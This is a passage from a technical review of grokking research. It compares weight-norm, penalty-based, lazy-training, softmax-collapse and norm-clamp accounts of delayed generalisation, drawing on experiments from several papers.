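In *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-world Datasets*, Golechha (2024) also reports no repeated runs with different random seeds. Golechha claims in the abstract that the three new measures have a "stronger correlation" with grokking than the norm does, but the paper contains no correlation coefficients, so the comparison relies on how the curves look. The first version of the paper printed the extra term with a plus sign, which would have made the weights shrink. The charts show a rising norm, so this was probably a misprint, and Golechha corrected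 it in a revision a month later. The revision also claims to "contradict" the hypothesis rather than "disprove" it, although its conclusion still refers to proof.

Another difficulty is that Golechha used λ = 0.01, well below the range in which Omnigrok's own MNIST runs followed the formula for the delay. The modified run may therefore have generalised because of the implicit regularisation that Liu and colleagues suspected at low λ. That regularisation could be weak or absent in tasks where the formula holds.

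The paper's second data set, the IMDb film reviews, does not help to decide between the accounts. Golechha repeated the Omnigrok experiment with the same settings, using a two-layer recurrent network that read each review as a sequence drawn from the 1,000 most frequent words. The norm fell as the network generalised, as the weight-norm explanation predicts, and Golechha did not repeat the run with the subtracted term. Because the norm and the new measures all changed together, the run can't show which of them matters. The chart also rescales every measure to between 0 and 1, which hides how much each one moved, and it begins at step 100, by which time the network in the original experiment had already memorised its reviews.

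### MNIST with other optimisers

A later experiment addresses some of these doubts. In *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent* (2026), Jiang, Voronin and colleagues from Sandia and Los Alamos National Laboratories trained a two-layer ReLU network on 1,000 MNIST images, with squared error and starting weights eight times the usual size. They compared AdamW, Adam without weight decay, and Levenberg–Marquardt, a preconditioned method. Preconditioning multiplies the gradient by a matrix that reflects how sharply the loss curves in each direction, so that training isn't slow in the flat directions.

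The network generalised with all three optimisers, while its norm rose, fell or stayed about the same depending on the optimiser. Five more seeds gave nearly the same curves. This is better evidence than Golechha's that the norm doesn't have to fall, because the experiment didn't require an extra term in the loss or a search for the right δ.

Jiang and colleagues favour a different explanation of the delay. They argue that a network with large starting weights at first behaves almost like a linear model with fixed features, and generalises only after it starts learning new ones. Preconditioning should speed up the first stage, and it did shorten the delay in their experiments. It also lowered the final test accuracy, which recovered when they switched to AdamW after 2,000 steps. Preconditioning thus sped up the early part of training but was not enough on its own to complete the later part.

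Jiang and colleagues got quite different results with cross-entropy. Following Omnigrok, they used 200 training images, starting weights multiplied by 100, and a three-layer network, with λ = 0.01 for every optimiser. Test accuracy stayed around 55% and then jumped to about 75%. The training loss was so close to zero that the computer stored it as exactly zero, so the gradient vanished and only weight decay still changed the weights. The choice of optimiser made almost no difference. They conclude that generalisation came solely from the falling norm, but that this does not refute their finding that the norm need not always change. They could not reproduce the behaviour with more training images.

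"Solely" needs some qualification, because shrinking all the weights of a ReLU network by the same factor leaves its predictions unchanged, apart from the effect of biases. Shrinkage alone is therefore unlikely to raise accuracy by 20 points. More likely, weight decay shrinks the logits until the training loss is no longer zero, and the gradient then returns and changes the direction of the weights. If so, the fall in the norm is essential because it restarts learning, though it doesn't itself produce the better solution.

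This would also explain why the two losses give different results. When a network with huge weights fits its data under cross-entropy, the gradient can disappear completely, and then the network's predictions can't change until the norm has fallen. Under squared error, small fitting errors usually remain, and AdamW enlarges the small gradients they produce, so the weights can keep changing direction whatever their norm. This is probably how Golechha's network generalised if its loss was squared error.

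## Grokking without an L2 penalty

If the weight norm does not have to fall, something else must be able to make a memorising network generalise. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau, 2025) replaces weight decay with penalties on other properties of the weights. The networks still grokked, and weaker penalties again meant longer delays.

### L1 and nuclear-norm penalties

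Under plain gradient descent, weight decay is equivalent to adding a multiple of the squared L2 norm to the loss. It shrinks each weight by a fixed fraction, so the weights never reach zero.

An L1 penalty adds a multiple of the sum of absolute values, Σ|wᵢ|, to the loss and moves every weight toward zero by the same amount at each step. If that amount is 0.0001, a weight of 0.01 reaches zero after 100 steps and a weight of 1 after 10,000, unless the gradient of the training loss opposes the change. This produces a sparse solution, in which most weights are zero.

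Penalising the nuclear norm has a similar effect on the patterns that make up a weight matrix. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each the product of one column and one row, with a strength called its singular value. The nuclear norm is the sum of these strengths. The penalty weakens every pattern by the same amount per step, so the weakest vanish first and only a few remain, which gives the matrix a low rank.

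### A formula for any penalty

Notsawo and colleagues prove a result about penalties in general. Let L be the training loss, h the penalty and λ its strength. Each training step is

W ← W − η(∇L(W) + λ∇h(W))

If η and λ are small enough, training has two phases. In the first, the gradient of the training loss dominates. The loss falls by at least a fixed fraction per step, while the weights stay within some distance r of their starting values W₀. The theorem requires that

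4·L(W₀) < r²·χ

where χ is the lowest value of ‖∇L‖²/L within distance r of W₀. In other words, the loss surface around the starting point must be steep enough for training to fit the data before the weights have moved far.

The second phase begins when the training loss and its gradient are close to zero. Even a very weak penalty now determines where the weights go. It moves them through solutions that fit the data, towards the one with the lowest h. The extra time this takes is

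Δt = D² / (ηλτ)

where D is the distance from the weights at memorisation to the nearest minimum of the penalised loss, and τ sets how close to the lowest h the network has to get. Halving λ doubles this time but hardly changes the time to fit the data.

The theorem covers h but not test accuracy, so it predicts grokking only if the solution with the lowest h also generalises, which depends on the task.

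Notsawo and colleagues state that Δt steps are both sufficient and necessary. But in their proof for the nuclear norm, the starting inequality only limits the remaining error from above, which shows that Δt steps are sufficient, not that they are necessary. Some penalties need fewer steps, such as ridge regression, where the time grows with the logarithm of the required precision, not with 1/τ. It is safer to treat the formula as an upper limit. The dependence on 1/(ηλ) is the part that their experiments support.

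### Why L1 finds a sparse answer and L2 does not

A model with two weights, x and y, is enough to show both phases. Suppose its only training example requires x + 2y = 2, and the true answer is the sparse one, x = 0 and y = 1. Gradient descent from zero with η = 0.1 halves the error at each step. After about 20 steps it has practically reached x = 0.4 and y = 0.8, which fits the example perfectly but is not the true answer.

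The L1 norm is 1.2 at this point and 1 at the true answer, so an L1 penalty moves the weights along the line of perfect fits towards the truth. The weights move at a constant speed and need 1/(ηλ) steps. With λ = 0.00001, that is a million steps, compared with 20 to fit the data.

An L2 penalty leaves the weights almost where they are, because (0.4, 0.8) already has the smallest L2 norm of any perfect fit. Larger starting weights don't help, because training would first reach some other point on the line and weight decay would then slowly move the weights to (0.4, 0.8). The error may fall late, as in grokking, but the weights would still end up at the wrong answer.

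Notsawo and colleagues ran the full-size version, which statisticians call sparse recovery. The unknown vector had 100 entries, only five of them non-zero, and the training data were 30 measurements, each a weighted sum of the entries. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.00001, the training error dropped to about 10⁻⁶ early, but the error in the recovered vector fell only much later. The delay was proportional to 1/(ηλ). A smaller ηλ therefore lengthened the delay, but it also made the final answer more accurate.

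The L1 penalty works only if the sparse vector has the smallest L1 norm of all the vectors that fit. Any change to the true vector that leaves all 30 measurements the same may shrink the five non-zero entries, which lowers the L1 norm, but it must also make some of the 95 zero entries non-zero, which raises it. The increase always outweighs the reduction when there are enough random measurements. With too few, a wrong vector can have the smallest L1 norm, and longer training won't help.

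L2 fails for the more basic reason that weight decay eventually removes every part of the solution that the measurements don't determine. With 100 unknowns, 30 random measurements capture on average only 30% of the true vector's squared length, so the other 70% is lost. Notsawo and colleagues prove that the starting weights don't affect how much is lost.

They also ran this case with a large starting vector and λ = 0.00001. The error fell abruptly late in the run, but the run never reached the correct answer. Following earlier work on linear models, they call this "grokking without understanding". This result is a reason not to identify grokking by the shape of a curve alone.

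The nuclear norm gave similar results on matrix completion, where the task is to fill in the missing cells of a table. Notsawo and colleagues used a 10-by-10 matrix of rank 2 and revealed 70 of its 100 entries. After the model had fitted these, its surplus singular values shrank to zero one after another, smallest first. With the same training settings, revealing the most informative entries shortened the delay considerably. This shows that the data affect the delay, but it isn't a practical way to reduce it, because choosing those entries requires knowing the structure of the complete matrix.

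### Modular addition and the effect of depth

Notsawo and colleagues also tested the same penalties on a network with a single hidden ReLU layer, trained on 40% of the pairs for addition modulo 97. It grokked with an L1, L2 or nuclear-norm penalty, and in each case the delay was longer when ηλ was smaller.

In the L1 run, the L2 norm rose after memorisation, and the network still generalised. This can happen because relying on fewer but larger weights can lower the L1 norm while raising the L2 norm. For example, four weights of 1 have an L1 norm of 4 and an L2 norm of 2. If three of them become zero and the fourth grows to 3, both norms are 3.

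This is cleaner evidence than Golechha's MNIST run, because nothing here rewarded a larger norm.

Notsawo and colleagues also tested a penalty on errors in the network's slope, which is how its output changes with its input. They trained a small network to imitate another, and stronger penalties made it generalise sooner. But this penalty uses the true slope at every training point, which gives the network extra information about the right answer, so the result is weaker evidence for a general rule about penalties.

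Depth can sometimes replace the penalty. In sparse recovery, Notsawo and colleagues wrote each entry of the vector as a product of several weights, one per layer. The model can represent the same vectors as before, but it learns them differently. With two layers, an entry is u·v, and the gradient for u is proportional to v. Entries therefore grow slowly while small and faster as they get larger. If all the weights start small, the entries with the strongest support in the data grow first and the rest stay near zero.

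This favours sparse answers without any L1 penalty. Deeper versions recovered the vector from fewer measurements but took longer to train. The result depends on small starting weights and concerns linear models, not the network trained on modular addition.

### From lazy training to feature learning

In *Grokking as the transition from lazy to rich training dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) explain how a network could grok without a penalty. A network's features are the quantities its inner layers compute from the input. In lazy training, the features barely change, and the network fits the data by changing how it combines them. Random initial features are usually enough to fit a small training set but not to predict new examples. On this account, the network generalises later because its features keep changing slowly after it has fitted the training data.

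Whether training is lazy depends largely on the scale of the output. Suppose a network has one weight in each of two layers and outputs α·u·v, where α is a fixed multiplier and both weights start at 1. With α = 1, raising the output by 1 means raising u·v from 1 to 2, so each weight grows by about 41%. With α = 100, u·v only has to rise from 1 to 1.01, so each weight grows by about 0.5% and the first layer, which computes the feature, hardly changes.

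The delay then depends on how fast the features change and how well the initial features suit the task. If they suit it well, the network can generalise without changing them much.

Large starting weights have a similar effect to a large α, because they also enlarge the outputs. So when Omnigrok delayed generalisation by enlarging the starting weights, it also made training lazier. Both accounts predict that larger starting weights lengthen the delay. In Omnigrok's account the norm has to fall before the network generalises, whereas in the lazy-training account the features have to change and the norm may move in either direction.

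This account's evidence for grokking without a penalty comes from shallow networks trained with squared error. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, repeated the test with other networks. In a shallow network with squared error, α controlled the length of the delay. In deeper networks, or with cross-entropy and no penalty, α changed how soon the network fitted the training data, but no value made it generalise, because something kept it from leaving the lazy phase.

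### Softmax collapse

Prieto and colleagues argue that with cross-entropy the obstacle is rounding error. Computers usually train networks using numbers with about seven significant digits, so adding anything smaller than about 0.0000001 to 1 leaves 1. In softmax, once the correct logit is about 16 higher than every other, the other exponentials are too small to change the sum. The computed probability of the correct answer is then exactly 1, and both the loss and the gradient for the correct logit are exactly 0. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse.

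They trained networks with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113 without weight decay, and counted the training examples affected by collapse at every epoch. With enough training data, test accuracy started to rise, then stopped when collapse set in. Higher numerical precision postponed collapse and let accuracy rise further, while lower precision did the opposite. When they trained on 40% of the pairs, collapse came before any improvement in test accuracy, even at the higher precision. In another run, they blocked the gradient for the correct logits from epoch 6,000 in a network that was already generalising, and the network stopped improving.

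The logits grow this large because scaling up the weights keeps lowering the loss after the network has fitted its training data. Prieto and colleagues compared the direction of each update with the direction of the weights, and the cosine similarity reached 0.9 in the output layers. At that similarity, about 80% of the update's squared length only scales up the weights.

They tested this explanation in two ways. The first was to replace the exponential in softmax with a function that grows more slowly:

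s(x) = x + 1 if x ≥ 0, and 1/(1 − x) if x < 0

"Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability" introduces StableMax, which replaces the exponential in softmax with a function s(x) that equals x + 1 for non-negative logits. For a logit of 16, the exponential is about 8.9 million, while s(x) is 17. Networks using StableMax grokked modular addition from 40% of the pairs without any penalty, and their weight norm rose substantially as they did so.

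Besides preventing rounding errors, StableMax changes the loss function, because it is equivalent to compressing the logits logarithmically before applying softmax. Label smoothing, which trains the network towards probabilities slightly below 1, also prevented collapse, but the network never fully generalised, so avoiding collapse is not always enough. The comparison between levels of precision is better evidence that rounding stops learning, because the loss function stays the same.

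The second test removed the scaling from each update. If g is the gradient, the modified version is

g⊥ = g − (W·g / W·W)·W

where W·g is the sum of the products of matching entries. Subtracting the last term removes the part of the gradient that points along the weights. With this method, called ⊥Grad, and no weight decay, a transformer reached 100% test accuracy on subtraction modulo 113 within 400 steps, without first overfitting. On modular addition, a network trained this way also generalised sooner than one with the best weight decay they found.

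This result is difficult to reconcile with the claim that the norm must fall. When ⊥Grad uses plain gradient descent, each step is at right angles to the weights, so by Pythagoras

‖W − ηg⊥‖² = ‖W‖² + η²‖g⊥‖²

The norm can only rise under this method, yet the delay nearly disappears. This result also supports the suggestion, from the online discussion of Omnigrok, that fixing the norm works by stopping the network from lowering its loss through scaling alone. However, the method slows the growth of the norm, so later steps change the direction of the weights more than they otherwise would. This raises the effective learning rate, which may account for some of the speed-up.

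On this view, weight decay causes grokking by pulling the weights back along the direction in which the gradient enlarges them. Prieto and colleagues checked this in the cross-entropy version of the MNIST experiment, where Jiang and colleagues saw the gradient vanish. Nearly all the training examples were in collapse from the start, and they stayed there unless weight decay was used. With weight decay, the norm fell, some examples came out of collapse, and test accuracy rose. This supports the explanation that the falling norm restarts learning in this experiment.

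The same reasoning may explain why Nanda and colleagues consistently found that transformers did not grok with an L1 penalty, an exception to the other findings on L1. Prieto and colleagues point out that scaling enlarges big weights by more than small ones, while L1 shrinks all weights by the same amount. In a network with large weights, the penalty may be too weak to prevent collapse.

Rounding in the softmax can't explain every failure to generalise. Prieto and colleagues also trained networks with squared error and no L2 penalty, and those with more than one hidden layer still failed to generalise, even though squared error involves no softmax and doesn't reward ever-larger outputs.

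The original division run from Power and colleagues generalised without weight decay after nearly a million steps, which also needs an explanation. Training on half the table may have given the network enough data to avoid complete collapse. Or the network may have been moved out of collapse by sudden spikes in the training loss, which adaptive optimisers such as Adam sometimes produce. Prieto and colleagues suggest this mechanism for spikes in general but leave the question open.

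### A linear model that needs its norm to grow

Growing weights can also help. *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models* (Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan, 2026) studies a model that separates two classes with a straight boundary, w·x + b = 0. The correct boundary passes through the origin. The paper uses no weight decay and a loss that, like cross-entropy, keeps falling as the outputs grow.

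During training, the direction of w approaches the best one, but the bias b can settle at a wrong value if the examples closest to the boundary include more of one class than the other. The boundary's distance from the origin is |b|/‖w‖. Since b stays bounded, this distance shrinks only because ‖w‖ keeps growing.

The norm grows roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps. Once b has settled, halving the boundary's error therefore requires squaring the step count, say from 1,000 to 1,000,000. Here delayed generalisation comes from a slowly rising norm, the reverse of the Omnigrok account. But this result depends on the correct boundary passing through the origin, so there is no reason to expect it in general.

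### A delay set by a weak signal

Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, give a formula for the delay in a model that groks without weight decay. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and one useful feature equal to s·y, where s is a small number. It also has d nuisance features, which are random and unrelated to the label. The model's output is

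f = u·v·(s·y) + w·z

where z contains the nuisance features and u, v and w are learned weights. Gning and Dohmatob call the model bilinear because u and v multiply each other. They train it with squared error.

Let θ = s·u·v be the contribution of the useful feature. Test accuracy is exactly Φ(θ/‖w‖), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ‖w‖ is the norm of the nuisance weights. Accuracy therefore depends on the ratio of θ to ‖w‖. The total norm combines the useful and nuisance weights, so it doesn't determine that ratio.

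The nuisance weights adapt quickly because, with n training examples, some nuisance features match the labels by chance. This can already give high training accuracy. The useful feature then takes over slowly. Without weight decay, θ follows approximately

dθ/dt = 2s(1 − d/n)·θ(1 − θ)

Here t is the number of steps times the learning rate. Growth is slow for three reasons. A weak signal produces a small gradient, the nuisance features have already removed most of the error that would drive learning, and θ grows in proportion to its own size, which is small at first. The time to generalise is approximately

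T = 1/(2s(1 − d/n)) · ln[(1 − θ₀)δ / (θ₀(1 − δ))]

where θ₀ is the starting value of θ and δ is the value it needs for the chosen test accuracy.

Gning and Dohmatob simulated the model with 400 examples and 360 nuisance features, and the measured times matched the formula. In this case, 95% test accuracy requires θ to reach 0.83. With s = 0.01 and θ₀ = 0.1, the formula gives T ≈ 1,900, or about 3,800 steps at a learning rate of 0.5. A signal ten times as strong cuts T to a tenth. Making θ₀ ten times smaller adds only about 1,200 to T, because θ₀ appears inside a logarithm in the formula.

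When d is close to n, generalisation also takes longer because the nuisance weights become so large that they strongly influence the output even if θ falls only slightly short. With 395 nuisance features instead of 360, θ has to reach 0.94 for the same test accuracy, and it grows more slowly.

The weight norm rises during this process. If u and v are equal and s = 0.01, both weights grow from 3.2 to 10 as θ rises from 0.1 to 1. If the nuisance weights start with a norm of 1, the total norm roughly triples as they fade.

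Weight decay opposes the growth of u and v, so increasing it lengthens the delay, which is the opposite of what Omnigrok predicts. In the example above, test accuracy never reaches 95% if λ is greater than about 0.00017.

The model leaves out an important part of the problem because it is given the useful feature, whereas a network learning modular addition has to construct its own. It also generalises without weight decay only if there are fewer nuisance features than examples. With more, the nuisance weights can fit every label exactly, which leaves no error to update θ, and test accuracy ends at chance. Softmax collapse also removes the gradient, though by a different mechanism. Without a penalty, learning can continue only while the training loss provides a gradient.

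The model also helps to explain the effect of depth in sparse recovery. Gning and Dohmatob point out that, for a given product θ = s·u·v, the smallest value of (λ/2)(u² + v²) is (λ/s)·|θ|. An L2 penalty on two weights therefore acts as an L1 penalty on their product, so what weight decay favours depends on how the weights combine to produce the output. This fits another result from Notsawo and colleagues, who found that weight decay did produce genuine grokking in sparse recovery with more than two layers and large starting weights.

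### Where the 1/λ law still holds

The norm account's 1/λ law is one case of a more general rule. After a network fits its training data, any weak, steady pressure can move it towards a different solution, in a time inversely proportional to ηλ, where λ is the strength of the pressure. Weight decay follows this rule when it is the main remaining pressure and the solutions it favours generalise. L1 and nuclear-norm penalties follow it on tasks with sparse or low-rank answers. In the bilinear model, the weak signal is the pressure, and s replaces λ.

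This may explain why Omnigrok's MNIST runs generalised sooner than the law predicts at low λ. If a second pressure of strength μ moves the network in the same direction as weight decay, the delay would be roughly proportional to 1/(η(λ + μ)). It would follow the 1/λ law when λ is much larger than μ, and level off when λ is much smaller. The MNIST results are consistent with this pattern. To confirm this explanation, we would need to measure μ independently, for instance from the delay at λ = 0, and then predict the delay at other values of λ.

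## Holding the norm fixed: the 2026 clamp experiments

Golechha's MNIST run showed that grokking does not require a falling weight norm, but the norm may still determine how long grokking takes. Truong, Doan and colleagues tested this on modular addition by fixing the norm at different values in different runs, and their experiments are the best current defence of the weight norm. They found that a norm about 9% higher doubles the time to generalise, but that the network doesn't need to reach any particular norm.

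### The critical norm

Truong, Doan and colleagues first let networks train freely with weight decay. The norm rose while a network memorised its training pairs, then fell as the network generalised. For a given p, the norm at generalisation was almost the same whatever fraction of the table the network had trained on, with a standard deviation of 1–2% of the mean. This value, the critical norm ‖W‖c, was about 54.6 for p = 59 and grew with p. It also depended on weight decay, so the task alone does not determine it.

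Such a narrow range suggests a threshold that the norm has to cross, but it would also appear if the norm had nearly settled at the level where weight decay balances the gradient by the time each network generalised. Observing more free runs can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Clamping the norm

The intervention, called a clamp, rescales the weights after every step, as Omnigrok's fixed-norm runs did. It starts after memorisation and holds the norm at

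‖W‖ = ρ‖W‖c

where ρ is the multiple under test. The direction of the weights can still change, and so can each layer's share of the total. Runs with different values of ρ have the same starting weights and training pairs, and they are identical until the clamp begins.

The clamp also cancels weight decay almost completely, because weight decay shrinks every weight by the same fraction and the rescaling reverses that shrinkage. Any progress a clamped network makes towards generalisation must therefore come from the gradient.

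The table below shows the median number of steps to reach 90% test accuracy for p = 59, with 40% of the pairs used for training and 16 runs per cell.

| ρ | Norm held at | η = 0.001 | η = 0.002 | η = 0.004 | η = 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 46.4 | 1,492 | 916 | 697 | 587 |
| 1.00 | 54.6 | 4,077 | 2,891 | 1,961 | 1,256 |
| 1.15 | 62.8 | 13,426 | 12,317 | 10,221 | 8,007 |
| 1.30 | 71.0 | 27,925 | 23,168 | 19,501 | 16,893 |

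The networks generalised at all four norms, so the critical norm is not a threshold. The result also contradicts the norm-ratio threshold conjectured in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, because a clamped norm stays constant for thousands of steps before the network generalises, so crossing a threshold can't trigger generalisation. A constant norm also can't serve as a progress measure in these runs, although its value affects how fast the network reaches the generalising solution.

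The effect on speed is large. At η = 0.001, raising ρ from 0.85 to 1.30 made generalisation take 19 times as long. Between 0.85 and 1.15, the times fit an exponential:

T ∝ exp(κρ), with κ ≈ 7.5

Raising ρ by ln 2 / 7.5, or about 0.09, therefore doubles the time. This is an empirical fit, and Truong, Doan and colleagues do not derive it from theory.

They repeated the experiment at other values of p and got exponents that fell from 7.9 at p = 41 to 7.1 at p = 71. They attribute the decline to chance and treat the exponent as shared across p. *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* (Truong, 2026), a follow-up by the same lead author, reports a slope of 0.094 per unit of norm at p = 97, where the critical norm is about 66. Multiplying the two gives an exponent of about 6.2, which continues the decline and makes a shared exponent doubtful.

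### Delay or prevention?

At ρ = 1.30 and η = 0.001, no network generalised within 20,000 steps. Truong, Doan and colleagues had used that budget in an earlier report and concluded that a high norm prevents grokking. Longer runs showed that the high norm delayed grokking at these settings but did not prevent it. With 30,000 steps, most of the networks generalised. In a further twelve runs with 160,000 steps, all of them did, and the slowest took fewer than 47,000.

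At this norm the delay was also shorter than the exponential predicts, by about 30% for p = 59 and 60% for p = 41. Truong, Doan and colleagues take this as a sign that the norm's effect saturates.

The follow-up raises the possibility that rounding error is responsible. Truong repeated the p = 59 experiment with about sixteen significant digits instead of seven. At ρ = 1.15, the precision made little difference. At ρ = 1.25, the seven-digit run generalised after about 25,000 steps, with 31% of its training examples in softmax collapse, while the sixteen-digit run had not generalised after 60,000. Truong calls the earlier transition spurious and leaves ρ = 1.25 out of the fit. This result is puzzling because Prieto and colleagues found that softmax collapse stops learning.

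From the precise run at ρ = 1.15, the exponential predicts about 26,000 steps at ρ = 1.25, which is close to what the less precise run took. If the more precise run at ρ = 1.25 is right, the time grows at least fivefold over that interval instead of doubling, and the exponential is reliable only up to about ρ = 1.15. It would then also be unclear again whether a high enough norm prevents generalisation altogether. Answering that would take long, high-precision runs at several values of ρ above 1.15.

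### Is it the norm or the clamp?

Rescaling the weights at every step could slow learning for reasons unrelated to the norm. At ρ = 1.00, clamped networks generalised at about the same time as free ones, so rescaling by itself causes little delay.

Truong ran a stricter test. After training a network freely for 800 steps, by which time it had memorised its training set, Truong continued from the same state in four ways. For p = 59, the median further steps needed were:

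- 24,162 with the norm held 15% above its current value
- 7,200 with the norm held where it was
- 4,225 with the norm free to fall
- 1,525 with the norm held lower by the same factor of 1.15

The clamped runs all used the same operation, so the differences between them come from the value at which it held the norm. The runs generalised in the same order for all twelve random seeds, and again at p = 97, where the free network needed 1,950 steps and the one with its norm held in place needed 6,600. This is the most direct evidence that a falling norm speeds up generalisation, although networks can generalise without it.

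Training soon undoes a single rescaling or a low starting norm. When Truong, Doan and colleagues started networks at a low norm and trained them freely, the norm drifted up towards ‖W‖c and the networks generalised at the usual time. Omnigrok's formula predicts no delay for these networks. It assumes that only weight decay changes the norm, but here the gradient raised it.

Holding the norm low might just be a form of stronger regularisation. To check, Truong, Doan and colleagues trained unclamped networks with weight decay λ between 1 and 8. Stronger decay gave a lower norm and faster generalisation, and networks clamped below ‖W‖c fell on the same curve. The researchers accept that they can't distinguish the speed-up below ‖W‖c from the effect of stronger weight decay.

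They make a stronger claim about the long delays above ‖W‖c, arguing that no setting of weight decay puts a free network at such high norms. The sweep doesn't establish this, because it included no value of λ below 1, and weaker decay generally leaves a higher norm. In the transformers of Truong, Truong and colleagues, the norm after generalisation was almost three times as high at λ = 0.1 as at λ = 1. Truong, Doan and colleagues compared weaker decay with clamping directly on sparse parity, and found that weaker decay did reproduce the delays of networks clamped at high norms. It may do the same on modular addition.

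### From the norm to the logits

Multiplying all the weights by a constant also changes the size of the logits, so the clamp affects both the weight norm and the logits. Truong separated the two effects by dividing the logits by a fixed number τ, called the temperature, before the softmax. Because τ is not a weight, it can shrink the logits while the clamp holds the norm fixed.

For p = 59, raising ρ from 1.00 to 1.15 increased the median time to generalise from 3,675 to 12,600 steps. Truong then kept ρ at 1.15 and raised τ from 1 to 1.7, which reduced the time to 3,450 steps. Setting τ to the value that restored the logits to their original size removed 83% of the extra delay for p = 59 and 89% for p = 97. The time to memorise changed by no more than 50 steps, so raising the temperature doesn't speed up learning in general.

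Under cross-entropy, then, the norm acts mainly through the size of the logits. This fits the experiments by Prieto and colleagues, in which large logits left the network with too little gradient to learn from. In the extreme case, softmax collapse, rounding stops learning altogether, but large logits can slow learning well before that point.

The size of the logits is also a more informative measure than the norm. It accounted for 97% of the variation in the logarithm of the time to generalise across twelve combinations of norm and temperature at each of two values of p. Adding ρ improved the fit by only one or two percentage points. But Truong measured the logits at the moment of generalisation, so this result is not a forecast.

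Under squared error, the targets fix the size of the outputs, and the temperature can barely change that size. A 15% higher norm still made generalisation take 1.7 to 1.9 times as long, compared with 3.4 times under cross-entropy. Some other mechanism must be involved, and Truong does not identify it.

### LayerNorm

The clamp can only work this way if the norm affects the size of the outputs. Many transformers include LayerNorm, which rescales the numbers passed between layers to a standard size. Scaling the weights that feed into a LayerNorm step up or down therefore doesn't change what the network computes.

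Truong, Doan and colleagues tested this on a one-layer attention model. With LayerNorm, the total norm at generalisation was no longer nearly constant. It varied by 15–17% across training fractions, while the norm of the unembedding, the final matrix that produces the logits, varied by only 3–5%. The unembedding comes after the last LayerNorm, so it still sets the size of the logits. But holding its norm high delayed generalisation by at most a factor of about two, and clamping an earlier group of weights had a similar effect.

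Without LayerNorm, the delay again grew exponentially with the norm, but twice as steeply. The median times were 718, 6,608 and 73,966 steps at ρ = 0.85, 1.00 and 1.15, which gives an exponent of about 15.5. In this model, raising the norm by 4–5% of ‖W‖c doubles the delay. A network's weight norm is therefore hard to interpret without knowing where its normalisation layers are, and most large language models have many.

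### The effective learning rate

A rival explanation is that a large norm delays generalisation because it makes each training step relatively small. If only the direction of the weights matters, a step of fixed length turns a long weight vector less than a short one. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, call the relevant quantity the effective learning rate. For optimisers such as Adam, whose steps have roughly the same length whatever the size of the gradient, it is

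η̃ = η / ‖W‖

For plain gradient descent, the divisor is ‖W‖². Both formulas are exact only when rescaling the weights leaves the network's output unchanged.

Lyle and colleagues trained one-block transformers without LayerNorm on addition modulo 117, using 20% of the pairs and up to a million steps. They varied the learning rate and weight decay, and either left the norm free or periodically rescaled the weights to their starting norm. The networks with rescaled weights generalised quickly and consistently, while the others needed strong weight decay to do so. Among the networks with a free norm, the learning rate mattered more than weight decay.

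Lyle and colleagues conclude that the effective learning rate is responsible, not the norm by itself. But rescaling the weights to their starting norm keeps both the norm from growing and the relative step from shrinking, so we can't tell from the experiment which of the two matters.

The clamp table can test whether the effective learning rate controls the delay. From ρ = 0.85 to ρ = 1.15 at η = 0.001, the effective learning rate falls by a factor of 1.15 / 0.85, or 1.35, while the time to generalise grows ninefold. A second comparison, which appears in neither paper, uses two cells with different learning rates. The effective learning rate is about 30% higher with ρ = 1.30 and η = 0.002 than with ρ = 0.85 and η = 0.001, yet the networks took 23,168 steps to generalise instead of 1,492. If the effective learning rate controlled the delay, they should have generalised slightly sooner.

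The learning rate still has some influence. Multiplying η by eight shortened the time by a factor of 1.7 to 3.2, depending on the norm. But in networks without normalisation, the norm controls the timing far more strongly than the relative step size can explain.

In normalised networks, the effective learning rate is a better candidate, because the norm of the weights before a LayerNorm step has little effect on training except through that rate. However, when Lyle and colleagues added LayerNorm to their transformers, the networks with rescaled weights failed to generalise at all. Lyle and colleagues attribute this to the attention layer, whose inputs had become so large that it was hard to train. Applying weight decay to LayerNorm's own scale parameters solved the problem.

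With this set-up, the learning rate was kept too low for grokking for up to several hundred thousand steps and then raised. The network generalised when the rate was raised to 0.01, but not when it was raised to 0.001. The weight norm stayed roughly constant throughout, so the larger steps must have caused the generalisation. The relative step size can therefore control when a normalised network generalises, while the norm can control this in a network without normalisation.

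### Replications and exceptions

Both clamp papers are preprints, and the first shares three of its four authors with the paper on the norm-separation law. That law gives the delay when weight decay can shrink the norm, and Truong, Doan and colleagues present the exponential as its counterpart when the norm is held fixed.

*What Makes a Representational Prior Work?* (Howe, 2026) is the closest to an outside replication, although Howe thanks Truong for advice on the wider project. Howe clamped the norm of a one-layer transformer without LayerNorm at values from 35 to 70, using p = 97 and 30% of the pairs. Plain training was fast at a norm of about 45 and slowed 31-fold for each additional 10 units.

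Howe gives the slope as 0.344 per unit. Multiplying this by 45, roughly the norm at which free networks settled after generalising, gives an exponent of 15.5, almost the same as for the attention model of Truong, Doan and colleagues. The close agreement is partly luck, since Howe had only three runs per norm and the runs at the highest norms did not generalise within 50,000 epochs. It still supports the finding that un-normalised transformers are about twice as sensitive to the norm as the simpler networks.

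Howe also removed most of the effect by adding a loss term that rewarded the network for giving similar internal representations to training pairs with the same answer. With this term, each additional 10 units of norm slowed generalisation by only 22%.

In Howe's *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026), the same term pushed the norm to between 105 and 150 without a clamp, compared with about 50 in ordinary training, but 22 of 30 networks still generalised. Howe then trained 15 networks without the term but forced their norms to follow the same paths, and none generalised. A high norm therefore severely hinders ordinary training, but not a network that gets direct help finding the right representation.

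Keeping the logits small is not enough either. In another 20 runs, Howe grouped the training pairs at random instead of by answer. The extra term still kept the softmax from saturating, but no network generalised.

A different intervention suggests that the norm explains less of the ordinary variation between runs. *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction* (2026) combined the direction of one network's weights with the norm of another's, on modular addition and multiplication. This moved the delay only about 30% of the way towards that of the network supplying the norm, an influence the paper calls "genuine but weak". Swapping the norm of a single group of layers had no detectable effect.

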